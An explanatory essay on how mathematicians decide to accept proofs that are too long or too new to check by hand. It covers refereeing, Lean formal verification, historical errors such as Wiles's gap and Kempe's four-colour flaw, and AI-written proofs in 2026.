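# Verifying mathematical proofs that are too long or too new for people to check

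## What it takes to accept a proof

A proof deduces a statement, step by step, from statements that mathematicians already accept. These rest ultimately on a few axioms, which mathematicians accept without proof. A statement becomes a theorem when someone proves it. Until then it remains a conjecture, however strong the evidence, because most interesting statements cover infinitely many cases and testing cannot reach them all. As the number theorist Kevin Buzzard (2022) points out in *What is the point of computers?*, a computer can keep listing prime numbers without ever proving that there are infinitely many.

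Euclid proved in a few lines that there are infinitely many primes. If you multiply together the primes on any finite list and add one, dividing the result by any prime on the list leaves a remainder of one, so no prime on the list divides it. But every whole number above one has a prime divisor, so at least one prime is missing from the list. Therefore no finite list contains all the primes.

Even this short proof relies on an earlier theorem (every whole number above one has a prime divisor) and leaves the reader to fill in small steps. Research papers, written by specialists for other specialists, do both on a far larger scale. They cite results from dozens of papers and skip whatever those readers would find routine. A published proof is closer to a set of directions than to a complete deduction, and accepting it means judging that a trained reader could fill in the rest.

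No official body decides for all of mathematics whether to accept a proof. An author usually posts the manuscript on a public server, where specialists read it and send questions. The author also submits it to a journal, whose editor asks one or more expert referees to read the proof and judge whether it is correct. After publication, other mathematicians use the theorem in their own work and sometimes find an error that the referees missed. Most people who rely on a theorem have read little or none of its proof. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* describes a bottleneck of trust, in which no researcher can personally check every result that new work needs, so mathematicians rely on papers by people they know or from journals they trust.

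The Clay Mathematics Institute's prize rules (2022) are the nearest thing to a written standard for accepting a proof. The institute offers a million dollars for the solution of each of seven famous problems, and its three conditions concern how the mathematical community treats a solution over time. A recognised outlet must have published the solution, two years must have passed since then, and the solution must have won general acceptance among mathematicians worldwide. The institute alone decides whether a solution has won that acceptance.

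Mathematicians sometimes read less of a proof than outsiders might expect. Peter Scholze, a Fields medalist, and Dustin Clausen built a new theory on one very technical theorem. Kevin Buzzard recalls that at the end of 2020, Scholze asked him whether a study group at Imperial College London had gone through all the details of the proof. It had not, and other mathematicians had given Scholze the same answer. Scholze suspected that only he and Clausen had ever read the proof carefully, and that this might still be true after refereeing.

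### Three separate questions

Anyone deciding whether to believe a result has to answer three questions: whether the statement proved is the theorem the author claimed or a weaker or different one, whether the argument proves that statement, and whether anyone knows why the theorem is true. A referee who works through a good paper answers all three in a single reading, so people rarely need to tell them apart in ordinary practice. With computer-checked and AI-written proofs, people often know the answer to one or two of these questions but not the rest.

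The formal statement can be wrong even when everything else is in order. In October 2026 the AI company OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, about 290 of them with code for Lean, a program that checks proofs. According to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on Buzzard's blog, in around 38 of those cases the code does not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had never claimed that it did, but a reader who saw only "comes with Lean code" would have wrongly concluded that Lean had checked the main theorem.

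It is also easy to produce a correct proof that people can't understand. In 2020 Mario Carneiro used a program to translate a computer-checked proof of the prime number theorem from another system into Lean. The theorem describes how primes become rarer among larger numbers. The output was tens of thousands of lines of primitive code with no comments. Buzzard writes that it met the formal definition of a proof, but that a human reader could learn nothing from it except that the theorem was true. In a more important example, OpenAI announced in 2026 solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, that break down in finite time. Seven specialists in computer-checked proof write in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues, 2026) that there seems to be little doubt that the solution is correct, although the proof in ordinary prose is mostly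 incomprehensible.

The reverse happens too: mathematicians often have a good idea of why a statement ought to be true years before anyone can prove it.

How much understanding matters depends on what a person wants the theorem for. Someone who only needs to use the theorem in another argument can do without understanding its proof. Reactions to the proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026 divided along this line. One day after the proof's release, the maintainers of Lean and its library, Mathlib, declared "full confidence" that it was correct, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). According to AIAIAI.FYI's *Clay Institute says Anthropic's Riemann proof is historic but withholds $1 million* (2026), the Clay institute holds that a computer check alone does not meet the prize rules, and that mathematicians must also understand the proof. The two positions are compatible,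 since the first is about correctness and the second is mainly about understanding.

Alex Kontorovich, a mathematician at Rutgers University and a former journal editor, told the Simons Foundation that a journal evaluates whether a paper is interesting as well as whether it is correct. Interest has no bearing on whether to believe a proof, and Lean will certify a statement as trivial as 17 plus 18 equals 35.

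### How a proof outgrows its readers

Reading line by line works for most papers. It fails, or comes close to failing, for a few reasons that have little in common.

Some proofs are hard for people to check because they rely on computer calculations. In 1976, Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken announced a proof that four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring regions differ. Part of the proof was a computer calculation that ran for over a month. Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson's 1998 proof of the Kepler conjecture, on the densest way to pack equal spheres, included more than 23,000 inequalities that only a computer could check, and the referees eventually gave up checking that part.

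Length is a different obstacle, because a person could check any given page of a proof and still never get through them all. Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, from the 1990s, draws on so many earlier papers that very few people can have read everything it depends on. In 2026 Claude, Anthropic's AI system, wrote a complete computer-checked proof of the theorem in 11 days. It was 13 million lines long.

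Readers can get stuck on a proof's new ideas well before its length becomes a problem. In 2012, Shinichi Mochizuki posted a claimed proof of the abc conjecture, which concerns how the prime factors of two numbers relate to those of their sum. The proof rests on a theory he developed largely alone, and specialists still disagree about whether one step holds.

Machines have also written proofs that nobody has read. OpenAI's 722 papers are a large-scale example, but the clearest example is the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a statement from 1859 about a function that encodes the prime numbers. Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, found the proof working with Claude. As Maier (2026) notes in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, Alpöge released no paper, only a four-page note and Lean source code. The code has 17 million lines, which would take more than six months to read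 at a line a second, day and night.

### A small theorem in Lean

The usual remedy in all these cases is a formal proof, which is written in a computer language and in which every step follows a fixed logical rule, so checking a step takes no mathematical judgement. People write and check formal proofs in programs called proof assistants. The first ones appeared in the 1960s, and those in use today include HOL Light, Isabelle and Rocq (formerly Coq). Lean, which Leonardo de Moura started in 2013, is the most popular with mathematicians, according to *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026), a mathematician's guide to using it.

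A piece of school algebra is enough to show how it works. Multiply out (x + y)(x + 2y)(x + 3y) and the answer is x³ + 6x²y + 11xy² + 6y³. On paper this takes a minute. Starting from the axioms of arithmetic alone, Buzzard estimates, it takes something like 30 lines, because the axioms allow only tiny moves, such as swapping two neighbouring terms or shifting one pair of brackets, and tidying up the terms takes a great many of them. In Lean, with its library loaded, the whole thing looks like this:

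```
import Mathlib

theorem multiply_out (x y : ℝ) :
    (x + y) * (x + 2*y) * (x + 3*y) = x^3 + 6*x^2*y + 11*x*y^2 + 6*y^3 := by
  ring
```

The opening line loads Mathlib, a shared library of definitions and theorems built by Lean's users. Lean's core has no real numbers, so Mathlib constructs them from the fractions and includes proofs of familiar facts about them, such as that the order of multiplication doesn't matter. It has a single definition of each basic object so that theorems by different people can be used together, and human experts review additions. Taylor says it has over two million lines and covers most of undergraduate mathematics and a good part of graduate study. According to slides by Lean's developers from June 2026, it contains more than 270,000 theorems by over 750 contributors.

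The next part, from the word "theorem" up to the sign ":=", is the formal statement, the theorem as written in Lean's language. It names the theorem, declares that x and y stand for any real numbers, and sets out the equation. Lean checks that the statement is meaningful, which requires every symbol to have a definition and the parts to fit together. A meaningful statement may still be false, or may differ from what its author had in mind. Buzzard's blog post gives a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem that Lean accepts as a statement, although a mistake about zero makes it false. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* therefore separates the question of whether a theorem has a valid proof from the question of what its statement means. Lean can settle the first question, but the second needs a person to compare the formal statement with the claim in ordinary language.

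The proof follows ":= by" and is here the single word "ring". This is a tactic, a small program that builds a piece of proof automatically. It is designed for algebraic identities like this one. It rearranges both sides into a common form and assembles the many small steps into a full deduction, which the user normally never looks at.

Lean then passes that deduction to its kernel, the small part of the program that checks each step against the rules of Lean's logic. The theorem counts as proved only if every step passes. So nobody has to trust the "ring" tactic, because the kernel would reject any faulty deduction it produced. It also doesn't matter whether a student, an expert or an AI system wrote the proof, since the kernel applies the same rules to all of them. The kernel can have bugs too, so Lean's developers recommend also running several independent checkers, as Breitner (2026),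 one of those developers, explains in *Riemann con leche*.

If the author had typed 12 instead of 11, the equation would be false, because when x and y are both 1, the left side is 24 and the right side is 25. The tactic could not build a deduction, and Lean would report an error. The error alone would not prove the equation false, because Lean also reports an error when the proof given for a true statement does not work.

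Accepting a proof also requires knowing what it assumes. Adding the line `#print axioms multiply_out` makes Lean list every axiom the theorem depends on, including those behind the parts of Mathlib it uses. For this theorem, the list contains only the three standard axioms of ordinary Lean proofs. Roughly, `propext` treats two statements as equal when each implies the other, `Classical.choice` allows one to pick a member from any collection that has one, and `Quot.sound` makes related objects equal after they are grouped together, much as 1/2 and 2/4 are the same number. The Lean Language Reference calls all three benign. Users can also declare their own axioms, and a false one would invalidate every proof that depends on it. A longer list is therefore a reason not to accept the proof yet, because it then works only if the extra assumptions are true.

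The most common extra entry in unfinished work is "sorryAx". An author who cannot yet prove a step may write "sorry" in place of the proof, and Lean will accept the file with a warning. People who formalize long arguments do this constantly, first writing down all the intermediate results with "sorry" as each proof and then filling in the gaps one at a time. In the Zulip Chat Archive (2024), a record of the Lean community's message board, Kyle Miller told a beginner that Lean does not really treat "sorry" as an unfinished proof. Writing "sorry" invokes "sorryAx", an axiom from which anything follows, and users treat it as a gap by convention. With "sorry" in place of "ring", Lean would also accept the false equation with the 12 in it.

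A gap of this kind also affects every later theorem that uses the result. According to the Lean Language Reference, the editor will still mark such a theorem as successful because the theorem's own proof is complete. The gap may be many files away, but it appears in the list of axioms the theorem depends on.

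## What expert referees can certify

An ordinary paper has nothing like Lean's list of axioms. If the author skipped a step that doesn't work, or cited a theorem that doesn't quite cover the case, the mistake stays until a reader notices it.

When a manuscript is very long, the editor usually divides it and gives each referee the part closest to their field. A referee works through those pages, fills in the skipped steps and asks the author about any step they can't verify. A careful referee checks that a theorem cited from an earlier paper implies what the author needs, but usually trusts the proof without rereading it.

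Referees check some parts of a proof more carefully than others. They start with the places where earlier attempts at the problem failed. They try the argument on a small case whose answer they know. They also ask whether the same reasoning would prove something false, since it must then contain an error, even if nobody can yet find it. These tests are quick and expose many bad proofs. They are much less useful when a proof is nearly right, because a false lemma (an intermediate result) in such a proof usually looks just like a true one.

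Referees also consider the author's record. They give an established expert the benefit of the doubt on a page that looks routine, but may not read a stranger's claimed proof of a famous conjecture at all. This is partly excusable, since a German prize offered in 1908 for a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem drew 621 wrong ones in its first year, by Anthropic's count.

### The gap in Wiles's proof

Fermat's Last Theorem says that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. By 1986 mathematicians had shown that any solution would produce an elliptic curve (a curve given by a certain kind of cubic equation) that could not be modular, meaning that it could not match any of the highly symmetric functions called modular forms. Andrew Wiles could therefore prove the theorem by proving that every elliptic curve of the relevant kind is modular.

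Wiles worked on this for seven years, mostly in secret. In his autobiographical essay for the Shaw Prize, he writes that he believed he had finished in May 1993, and he presented the proof at a conference in Cambridge that June. He compared two algebraic objects, one built from all the candidates for a match and the other from the matches that come from modular forms. If the two objects are the same, the curves are modular. Wiles had reduced showing that they are the same to showing that a certain finite group, called a Selmer group, was no larger than a number he could calculate. To prove this upper limit, he extended a recent method of Victor Kolyvagin and Matthias Flach.

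Wiles submitted 200 pages to *Inventiones Mathematicae*, whose editor split them among six reviewers, according to Nautilus' *How Math's Most Famous Proof Nearly Broke*. Nick Katz, a Princeton colleague of Wiles, spent two months on one part with the French mathematician Luc Illusie. Whenever they could not follow a step, Katz emailed Wiles, who sent back an explanation. In late August one explanation did not satisfy them. When Wiles looked again, he saw that his construction did not give the upper limit he needed.

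Katz had already checked the Kolyvagin–Flach part early in 1993, by attending a graduate course that Wiles gave at Princeton largely for that purpose. He missed the gap while listening to the lectures and found it only when he had to account for each line on paper.

At first the repair looked easy. In December 1993 Wiles told other number theorists publicly that the calculation was incomplete, and he found the remedy in September 1994, after more than a year of work, with help first from Katz and then from his former student Richard Taylor. He returned to an approach he had dropped years earlier. Taylor and Wiles proved that, in a basic case, the object built from modular forms has a special structure that forces the two objects to be equal, so they did not have to limit the size of the Selmer group directly. They did this by enlarging the problem in many ways, each time allowing a few extra,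 carefully chosen primes, and comparing the results. Wiles's other arguments then extended the basic case to the rest.

The number theorist Gerd Faltings wrote in *The Proof of Fermat's Last Theorem by R.Taylor and A.Wiles* (1995) that Taylor and Wiles's paper "does not close this gap but circumvents it". The new argument takes up 20 of the 129 published pages, and a review of Wiles's paper on the course website *Math 252* describes the finished proof as very close to the outline Wiles gave in his lectures.

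Refereeing worked here, but few papers are refereed under such favorable conditions. The theorem was the most famous in mathematics, and two specialists could spend a whole summer on one portion of the manuscript. Even then, they found the gap because an answer left them unconvinced, and finding it took persistence as much as knowledge.

### Errors that stood for years

Vladimir Voevodsky, who won the Fields Medal in 2002 for work in algebraic geometry, documented a failure of checking in his own work in *The Origins and Motivations of Univalent Foundations* (2014). A paper he wrote in 1992–93 became a foundation for his field, and several groups studied it in seminars and built on it. In 1999–2000 he lectured on the material while the mathematician Pierre Deligne took notes and checked every step. Voevodsky discovered only then that the proof of a key lemma was wrong and that the lemma could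 not be salvaged as stated. A weaker, more complicated lemma was enough for all the applications, and he published the corrected argument in 2006.

Around 1990, Voevodsky and Mikhail Kapranov published a theorem about abstract shapes. In 1998, Carlos Simpson posted an argument that the theorem could not be true, but he could not show where their proof went wrong, so readers had no easy way to tell which side had made the mistake. Voevodsky remained sure of the theorem until the autumn of 2013. The error was confirmed a quarter century after he made it, according to Nautilus' *In Mathematics, Mistakes Aren't What They Used to Be*.

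Other researchers had meanwhile stopped relying on the disputed theorem, so informal doubt limited the damage, but nobody pressed the two authors to settle the matter. Voevodsky blamed a system of trust based on reputation. In his experience, people hardly ever check a technical argument in detail if a trusted author wrote it and it resembles arguments they already accept. In a 2012 interview, which Rodin (2022) quotes in *Univalent Foundations and Applied Mathematics*, he had warned that papers would become too hard to check in detail and that errors would then accumulate. He spent much of the rest of his career on proof assistants.

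The trouble with the classification of finite simple groups was a missing part of the proof. A group is a collection of operations, such as the rotations of a cube, that one can combine and undo. The finite simple groups are the basic pieces from which all finite groups are built, somewhat as whole numbers are built from primes. The theorem classifies all of them into 18 infinite families and 26 exceptions. Its proof runs to more than 10,000 pages in several hundred articles by about a hundred authors. One early part, a 1963 paper by Walter Feit and John Thompson, is 255 pages long.

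When Daniel Gorenstein, who had coordinated much of the work on the classification of finite simple groups, announced in the early 1980s that the proof was complete, one family of cases, the "quasithin" groups, still depended on a long manuscript that Geoffrey Mason had neither finished nor published. Michael Aschbacher and Stephen Smith later did this part afresh in two volumes of more than 1,200 pages, published in 2004. Aschbacher recalled in *Highly Complex Proofs and Implications of Such Proofs* (2005) that in the mid-1990s he still often called the classification a theorem, although he knew that formally it was not one.

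The missing part had never reached a journal in finished form, so no referee had approved a false argument. But each referee sees one paper, and nobody was assigned to check that the several hundred papers fit together without a gap. Mathematicians used the classification throughout those two decades, and their results survived because the list turned out to be right.

### How often published proofs are wrong

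The figures mathematicians quote for the rate of errors in published papers are very weak. Leslie Lamport, a computer scientist, wrote in *How to Write a Proof* (1995) that as many as a third of papers in mathematical journals might contain mistakes, including false theorems, but he called the evidence anecdotal. In his best anecdote, he was expanding a half-page proof from a standard topology textbook for a class, and he had written five pages before he realised that the original was wrong.

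Voevodsky's record gives an actual count, reported in Nautilus, of two errors in about 60 papers, or roughly 3 percent. Even if those papers were a fair sample of one author's work, a count this small would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from under half a percent to about 11 percent. It also includes only the errors that someone found, and his papers drew far more attention than most. For a proper estimate, someone would have to recheck every proof in a random sample of published papers and separate the slips from the errors that invalidate a theorem. Neither figure comes from such a study. Errors found while formalizing papers are better evidence, though people do not choose papers to formalize at random.

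If a theorem depended on 50 papers, and each independently had a 2-in-60 (about 3 percent) chance of a serious error, the chance that all 50 were sound would be about 18 percent. Yet established theorems turn out to be false far less often than this would suggest, probably because most errors in important papers can be repaired, as Wiles's and the first of Voevodsky's were. An expert's approval is therefore better evidence that a theorem is true than that its proof is correct as written. That evidence is weaker for more original work, because fewer people know which repairs to expect.

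### Belief as a social process

The computer scientists Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis had argued long before, in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (1979), that this informal checking gives mathematicians their grounds for believing a theorem. The author tries the theorem out on colleagues, and referees read it. Others then teach it, simplify the proof and use the result in their own fields. If it holds up through all this, mathematicians come to believe it. Formal logic plays almost no part in this process. They wrote of formal deductions that for almost all theorems "no such deduction ever took place or ever will", a sentence Bernstein (2025) quotes in *Papers with computer-checked proofs*.

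De Millo, Lipton and Perlis criticized program verification, the attempt to prove mathematically that software does what its specification requires. They expected such proofs to be long and dull. Nobody would discuss them or reuse their ideas, so they would never go through the social process by which mathematicians come to trust a proof. A computer's report that a proof had passed would therefore be poor grounds for belief.

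Edsger Dijkstra called the paper by De Millo and his colleagues "a political pamphlet from the Middle Ages". Lamport objected in a letter that a general election does not decide whether a theorem is correct. Lamport was right about truth, but the paper was mainly about belief, and a person who has not followed a proof has to go by what other people have done with it. Voevodsky's lemma is more damaging to their social account. Several groups studied and used it for about seven years, as that account requires, and none of them saw the mistake.

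Others answered that formal proof could take over part of the work. As Bernstein recounts, the mathematician Nicolaas de Bruijn argued in 1991 that referees who receive a computer-checked proof need not worry about correctness and can focus on whether the paper is interesting and new. This keeps the social process for the questions it handles best. Authors also have a reason to supply such proofs, because slow refereeing delays careers.

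For decades the obstacle to formal proof was the labour it took. In 2008 Thomas Hales estimated that a printed page of textbook mathematics typically took about a week of work. The cryptographer Bernstein reported in 2025 that checking the proofs in four of his own papers had taken a few weeks per paper, while everything else in the four together had taken about a year. He estimated a few months each for two further papers, because the libraries lacked the necessary background. He warns against extrapolating from his timings, which also predate the AI systems that now write formal proofs, including the 2026 proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. De Millo, Lipton and Perlis thought a formal deduction of that kind would never take place.

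Their other prediction has held up better. Colleagues can find little to discuss or teach in a proof of 13 million lines, even if every line is correct.

### A 940-page draft in public

On 20 November 2026, a few hours after Levent Alpöge announced his proof of the Riemann hypothesis with Claude, Ravi Vakil, a Stanford mathematician and president of the American Mathematical Society, posted Alessandro Masullo's unrefereed 940-page draft proof of the generalized Riemann hypothesis on his teaching blog. The generalized hypothesis extends the original statement to a large family of similar functions, and Masullo had worked on it for about 12 years. The number theorist Brian Conrad, his former doctoral supervisor at Stanford, had been reading the manuscript for months. The plan had been to bring Masullo to Stanford for a year to polish the text, and to announce the proof once enough experts had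 seen it. In *Hurried Announcement* (2026), Vakil wrote that the proof involved no AI and was "so far looking good", and he cited his faith in Conrad's judgement.

APPSO's *黎曼猜想一夜被"证明"两次，人类和AI都没赢* (2026), a Chinese news article, outlines Masullo's strategy for proving the Riemann hypothesis, which says that all the nontrivial zeros of the zeta function lie on one line. A classical formula equates a sum over the primes with a sum over these zeros. In 1998, Alain Connes recast it in a version that handles only finitely many primes. Masullo wanted to cover all the primes by cutting the calculation into pieces and showing that all but finitely many pieces contribute nothing. He would then measure functions so coarsely that only zeros in a narrow strip around the line registered, and shrink the strip.

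Few people could have judged the draft quickly by reading from the first page, because more than 300 pages develop older theory before the main argument begins. About three hours after the draft went up, theHigherGeometer (2026), a Mastodon user who had worked on similar material, commented only on the last appendix, saying that its hundred or so pages could be far shorter.

About eight hours after posting, Vakil added that several people had reported problems "identified with the assistance of different AI models" (Torres, 2026, *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*). *历时12年的纯人工黎曼猜想证明草稿《素数的音乐》仓促公开，AI浪潮下将迎来什么结局？* (2026), a report from the Chinese financial news agency 财联社, lists them from a summary by the mathematician John Baez. A key calculation may be wrong, one inference does not follow, and the part that should deliver the final conclusion has only placeholder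 text where the main theorem and its proof should be. Masullo said that the manuscript was not ready to submit or circulate, and that he had known it contained many errors. Conrad said that it was undergoing major revision. Vakil said that the problems would have to be resolved before anyone could accept the proof (IANS, 2026).

Frank Calegari, a number theorist who blogs as Persiflage, objected in *Initial Thoughts on RH* (2026) that Vakil's post implicitly lent the draft the authority of Vakil's office. He also passed on second-hand reports of earlier claims by Masullo that had made him sceptical, but told readers to treat the reports with great caution. Vakil relied largely on Conrad's reputation and Calegari on Masullo's, and neither could locate a faulty step that way.

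The readers with AI models were able to find an error. Searching for errors is easier than certifying a proof, because one bad step is enough and a specialist can check that step without mastering the other 900 pages. If the models had found nothing, that would have shown far less, since a model can miss a gap, as Katz did when he checked Wiles's proof in the spring of 1993.

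## Checking a proof that rests on computation: the four-colour theorem

If part of a proof is a calculation that only a computer can carry out, a referee can read every page of the paper and still not have checked the proof. The four-colour theorem was the first famous result proved this way. The proof made many mathematicians uneasy, and over the past fifty years they have tried most of the available ways to check such a proof on it.

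According to the four-colour theorem, any flat map can be coloured with four colours so that adjacent regions differ. Regions are adjacent if they share a stretch of border, not just a corner. Each region must be in one piece, because a map in which some regions have a detached territory like Alaska can need more than four colours. Francis Guthrie noticed in 1852 that four colours were enough for the counties of England, and asked whether the same was true of every map.

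### Kempe's proof and its flaw

Alfred Kempe, a barrister, published a proof in 1879. It stood for 11 years, and every correct proof since then has followed its plan.

If the theorem is false, some maps need five colours, and one of these has the fewest regions. Four colours are enough for any smaller map, so Kempe only had to show that they are enough for this one too. He could also assume that exactly three regions meet at every corner, since placing a small new region over a corner where more regions meet does not make a map easier to colour.

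Euler's formula for such a map is N − E + F = 2, where N is the number of corners, E the number of borders and F the number of regions, counting the outside. Every border has two ends and three borders meet at every corner, so 3N = 2E. Replacing N by 2E/3 in the formula gives 2E = 6F − 12. Each border is a side of two regions, so 2E is also the total number of sides. If every region had six or more sides, the total would be at least 6F, which is more than 6F − 12. Therefore some region has at most five sides, and so at most five neighbours. The 12 pentagons and 20 hexagons on a football have 180 sides in all, which matches 6F − 12 with F = 32.

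Merging that region into a neighbour gives a smaller map, which has a four-colouring. The task is then to put the region back and colour it. If it has three neighbours or fewer, a colour is always free.

The missing region's four neighbours may use up all the colours, say red, blue, green and yellow in that order around it. The red neighbour and every region you can reach from it by stepping only on red and green regions form a Kempe chain, and swapping red with green throughout the chain leaves the colouring valid. If the chain doesn't include the green neighbour, the swap frees red for the missing region. If it does, the chain and the missing region form a closed ring that separates the blue neighbour from the yellow one. The blue–yellow chain from the blue neighbour then can't reach the yellow one, so swapping blue with yellow along that chain frees blue.

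Kempe made his mistake in the case of a pentagon, a region with five neighbours. Suppose the neighbours' colours, in order, are red, blue, red, green and yellow. In the hard case, a blue–green chain links the blue neighbour to the green one, and a blue–yellow chain links it to the yellow one. The blue–green chain separates the second red neighbour from the yellow one, so Kempe turned that red neighbour yellow with a red–yellow swap. The blue–yellow chain separates the first red neighbour from the green one, so he turned it green with a red–green swap. The two swaps seemed to free red for the pentagon.

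Either swap is valid alone, but the two walls can cross at a blue region, and then the red–yellow swap may recolour part of the blue–yellow wall. The red–green chain can then pass through the gap, so that swapping its colours turns the green neighbour red. Percy Heawood published the flaw in 1890 and used what remained of the argument to prove that five colours are always enough. Kempe's proof was short and any mathematician could follow it, but the flaw is easy to miss because each step looks right unless the reader checks how the previous step affected it.

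### Unavoidable sets and reducible configurations

The successful proofs use larger clusters of regions, called configurations, instead of a single pentagon. A configuration is reducible if every four-colouring of the rest of the map extends to it, perhaps after some colour swaps, so a smallest counterexample can't contain it. A set of configurations is unavoidable if every smallest counterexample must contain at least one of them. An unavoidable set of reducible configurations therefore proves the theorem.

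George Birkhoff showed in 1913 that a diamond of four pentagons is reducible. Call them top, left, right and bottom. The left and right pentagons touch each other, and both touch the top and bottom ones. Six regions surround the diamond. Number them clockwise from the one that touches only the top pentagon, and suppose that their colours are red, green, red, blue, red, green. The top, left and right pentagons each border a red region and a green one, so only blue and yellow remain for them. They all touch one another and need three different colours, so this colouring can't be extended to the diamond. Thomas's *An Update on the Four-Color Theorem* (1998) shows how to change it.

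If the red–yellow chain from region 1 doesn't reach region 3, swapping its colours turns region 1 yellow, and possibly region 5 too. The diamond can then be red at the top, blue on the left, yellow on the right and green at the bottom. If the chain does reach region 3, it cuts region 2 off from regions 4 and 6, so a green–blue swap from region 2 turns it blue without changing the other two. The diamond can then be yellow at the top and bottom, blue on the left and green on the right.

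The six regions surrounding the diamond can be coloured in 31 essentially different ways. According to *Wolfgang Haken and the Four-Color Problem* (Wilson, 2016), 16 of these colourings extend directly to the diamond, and the other 15 do so after some colours are swapped.

Mathematicians prove that a set is unavoidable by a method called discharging, which Heinrich Heesch published in 1969. A small example is Paul Wernicke's 1904 result that a map in which no region has fewer than five sides must contain two adjacent pentagons or a pentagon next to a hexagon. Suppose such a map contains neither. Give each region a charge of 6 minus its number of sides, so that a pentagon gets 1, a hexagon 0 and a heptagon −1. The F regions have 6F − 12 sides in all, so the charges add up to 12.

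Each pentagon then sends a fifth of a unit of charge to each of its five neighbours, which by assumption all have at least seven sides. Pentagons drop to 0 and hexagons stay at 0. A heptagon could end up positive only if at least six of its seven neighbours were pentagons, but then two of those pentagons would be adjacent, which the assumption rules out. Regions with more than seven sides start too far below zero to become positive. So no region has a positive charge, yet the total is still 12, which is impossible.

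Wernicke's two configurations are too small to prove the theorem. A full proof needs more elaborate rules for moving charge, chosen so that every configuration in the resulting set is reducible.

### What people and the computer checked in 1976

Testing a configuration for reducibility means going through the colourings of the ring of regions around it. The number of colourings grows from 31 for a ring of 6 regions to 199,291 for a ring of 14. Heesch expected to need about 10,000 configurations, and he began testing them by computer in the 1960s with Karl Dürre. In 1971 Yoshio Shimamoto, who ran the computer centre at Brookhaven National Laboratory, proved that the whole theorem would follow if a certain 14-ring configuration were reducible in the way Birkhoff's diamond is. Heesch recognised it as one he had already listed as reducible in that way. Shimamoto asked for a recheck anyway, and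 a 26-hour computation showed that the listing was wrong.

Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken concentrated on the unavoidable set. They adjusted the discharging rules to produce configurations that were likely to be reducible. If the computer couldn't show that a configuration was reducible within a fixed time, as little as 30 minutes on the faster machine, they replaced it with others. They applied the final 487 rules by hand to about 10,000 neighbourhoods to show that the set was unavoidable, while the computer tested some 2,000 configurations for reducibility in about 1,200 hours. They estimated that a person working full time would need about five years to check the output for one of the harder configurations by hand. A later version of the proof needed 1,482 configurations.

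The Appel and Haken families checked much of the handwritten part. Haken's daughter Dorothea helped read the sections as they became available, and in the summer of 1976 Appel's daughter Laurel went through 700 pages of details. They had only five weeks for the final check, because Appel was about to leave for France and he and Haken feared that rivals were close to a proof.

The errors later found in Appel and Haken's proof were mostly in the part that people had checked, although sceptics had worried about the computer. A graph theorist quoted in Quanta Magazine's *The Four-Color Theorem Gets a Rare New Proof* (2026) recalls people asking what would happen if a power surge made the computer miss the one configuration that mattered. Ulrich Schmidt, a master's student in Aachen, spent a year checking the discharging argument, got through about 40 percent of it and found a significant error.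 Appel and Haken corrected it in a 1989 book, along with several errors that others had found. As late as 1998, Thomas knew of no one who had independently verified all of the handwritten part.

### A simpler proof, and several sets of programs

Neil Robertson, Daniel Sanders, Paul Seymour and Robin Thomas tried to check Appel and Haken's proof but soon gave up, deciding that writing their own would be a better use of their time. Their proof, published in 1997, follows the same plan with 633 configurations and 32 discharging rules. They also wrote the discharging argument in a formal language, as about 13,000 lines that a computer can check. In principle a person can read every line, though Thomas admitted that he and his co-authors lacked the persistence.

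With the new proof, readers no longer had to trust the hand analysis of 10,000 neighbourhoods, but they still had to trust two lemmas that were checked by computer. In *Discharging cartwheels*, Robertson, Sanders and colleagues (2014) gave no proof of these lemmas and asserted that they had verified them by computer. Anyone could download the programs and run them in a few hours. Other people provided a stronger check by writing their own programs. Two of Thomas's students each verified one of the lemmas, one of them with a program in a different language, and Gašper Fijavž, a student of Bojan Mohar, confirmed both with separate programs.

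Thomas conceded that nobody had proved the compiler correct or the hardware infallible. But he thought a computer error that appeared identically on every machine, compiler and operating system was far less likely than a human slip in the same amount of casework. He was probably right about machines, but programmers' mistakes are a greater danger. Gonthier pointed out in *Formal Proof* (2008) that running the same code several times is weak evidence because it can't expose those mistakes. Separately written programs are much better evidence, although two programmers working from the same description can still misread it in the same way.

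### Putting the programs inside the proof

In 2000 the computer scientist Georges Gonthier tried to prove with the proof assistant Coq (now Rocq) that part of the 1997 code was correct. He proved that the code met a specification, but this left open whether the specification was right. The only way to settle that was to formalize the proof of the whole theorem, which he finished in 2005.

Writing out every reducibility check as a chain of logical steps would have been infeasible, since a single configuration can involve 20 million cases. Gonthier instead wrote a reducibility test as a program inside Coq and proved once that any configuration that passes it is reducible. Coq then only has to run the program on each configuration, and the formal proof that the configuration is reducible is a couple of lines long.

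Gonthier was surprised that this computational part took only a few months of part-time work, while the basic graph theory took a few years. Earlier authors had relied on pictures and on facts everyone in the field knew, such as that a closed loop has an inside and an outside. Coq accepts neither, so he rebuilt the subject by describing maps instead with permutations of points at the corners of regions.

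With the formal proof, readers no longer have to trust the programs written for this theorem or the arguments linking them to it. They still have to trust the processor, the operating system, a compiler and Coq itself. Gonthier's *A computer-checked proof of the Four Colour Theorem* observes that all of these have been used for many other jobs, and so have probably been tested more than the mind of a mathematician reviewing a manuscript. Readers must also check that the formal statement expresses the theorem, which means reading about 30 lines of definitions about maps and 200 about real numbers, out of some 60,000 lines.

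### The 2026 proof

Formal proof did not become the standard for later work on the theorem. In March 2026 Inoue, Kawarabayashi and four colleagues posted a new proof, *The Four Color Theorem with Linearly Many Reducible Configurations*. It uses 8,202 configurations, far more than the 1997 proof, so that maps can be coloured faster. The earlier proofs guarantee one reducible configuration at a time, so colouring a map with n regions takes about n² steps. The new proof shows that every map has either many well-separated reducible configurations or loops of a few regions that also let one shrink the map. Handling them together cuts the time to about n log n steps. An October follow-up, *Four-Coloring Planar Graphs in Linear Time* (2026), brings it down to a multiple of n.

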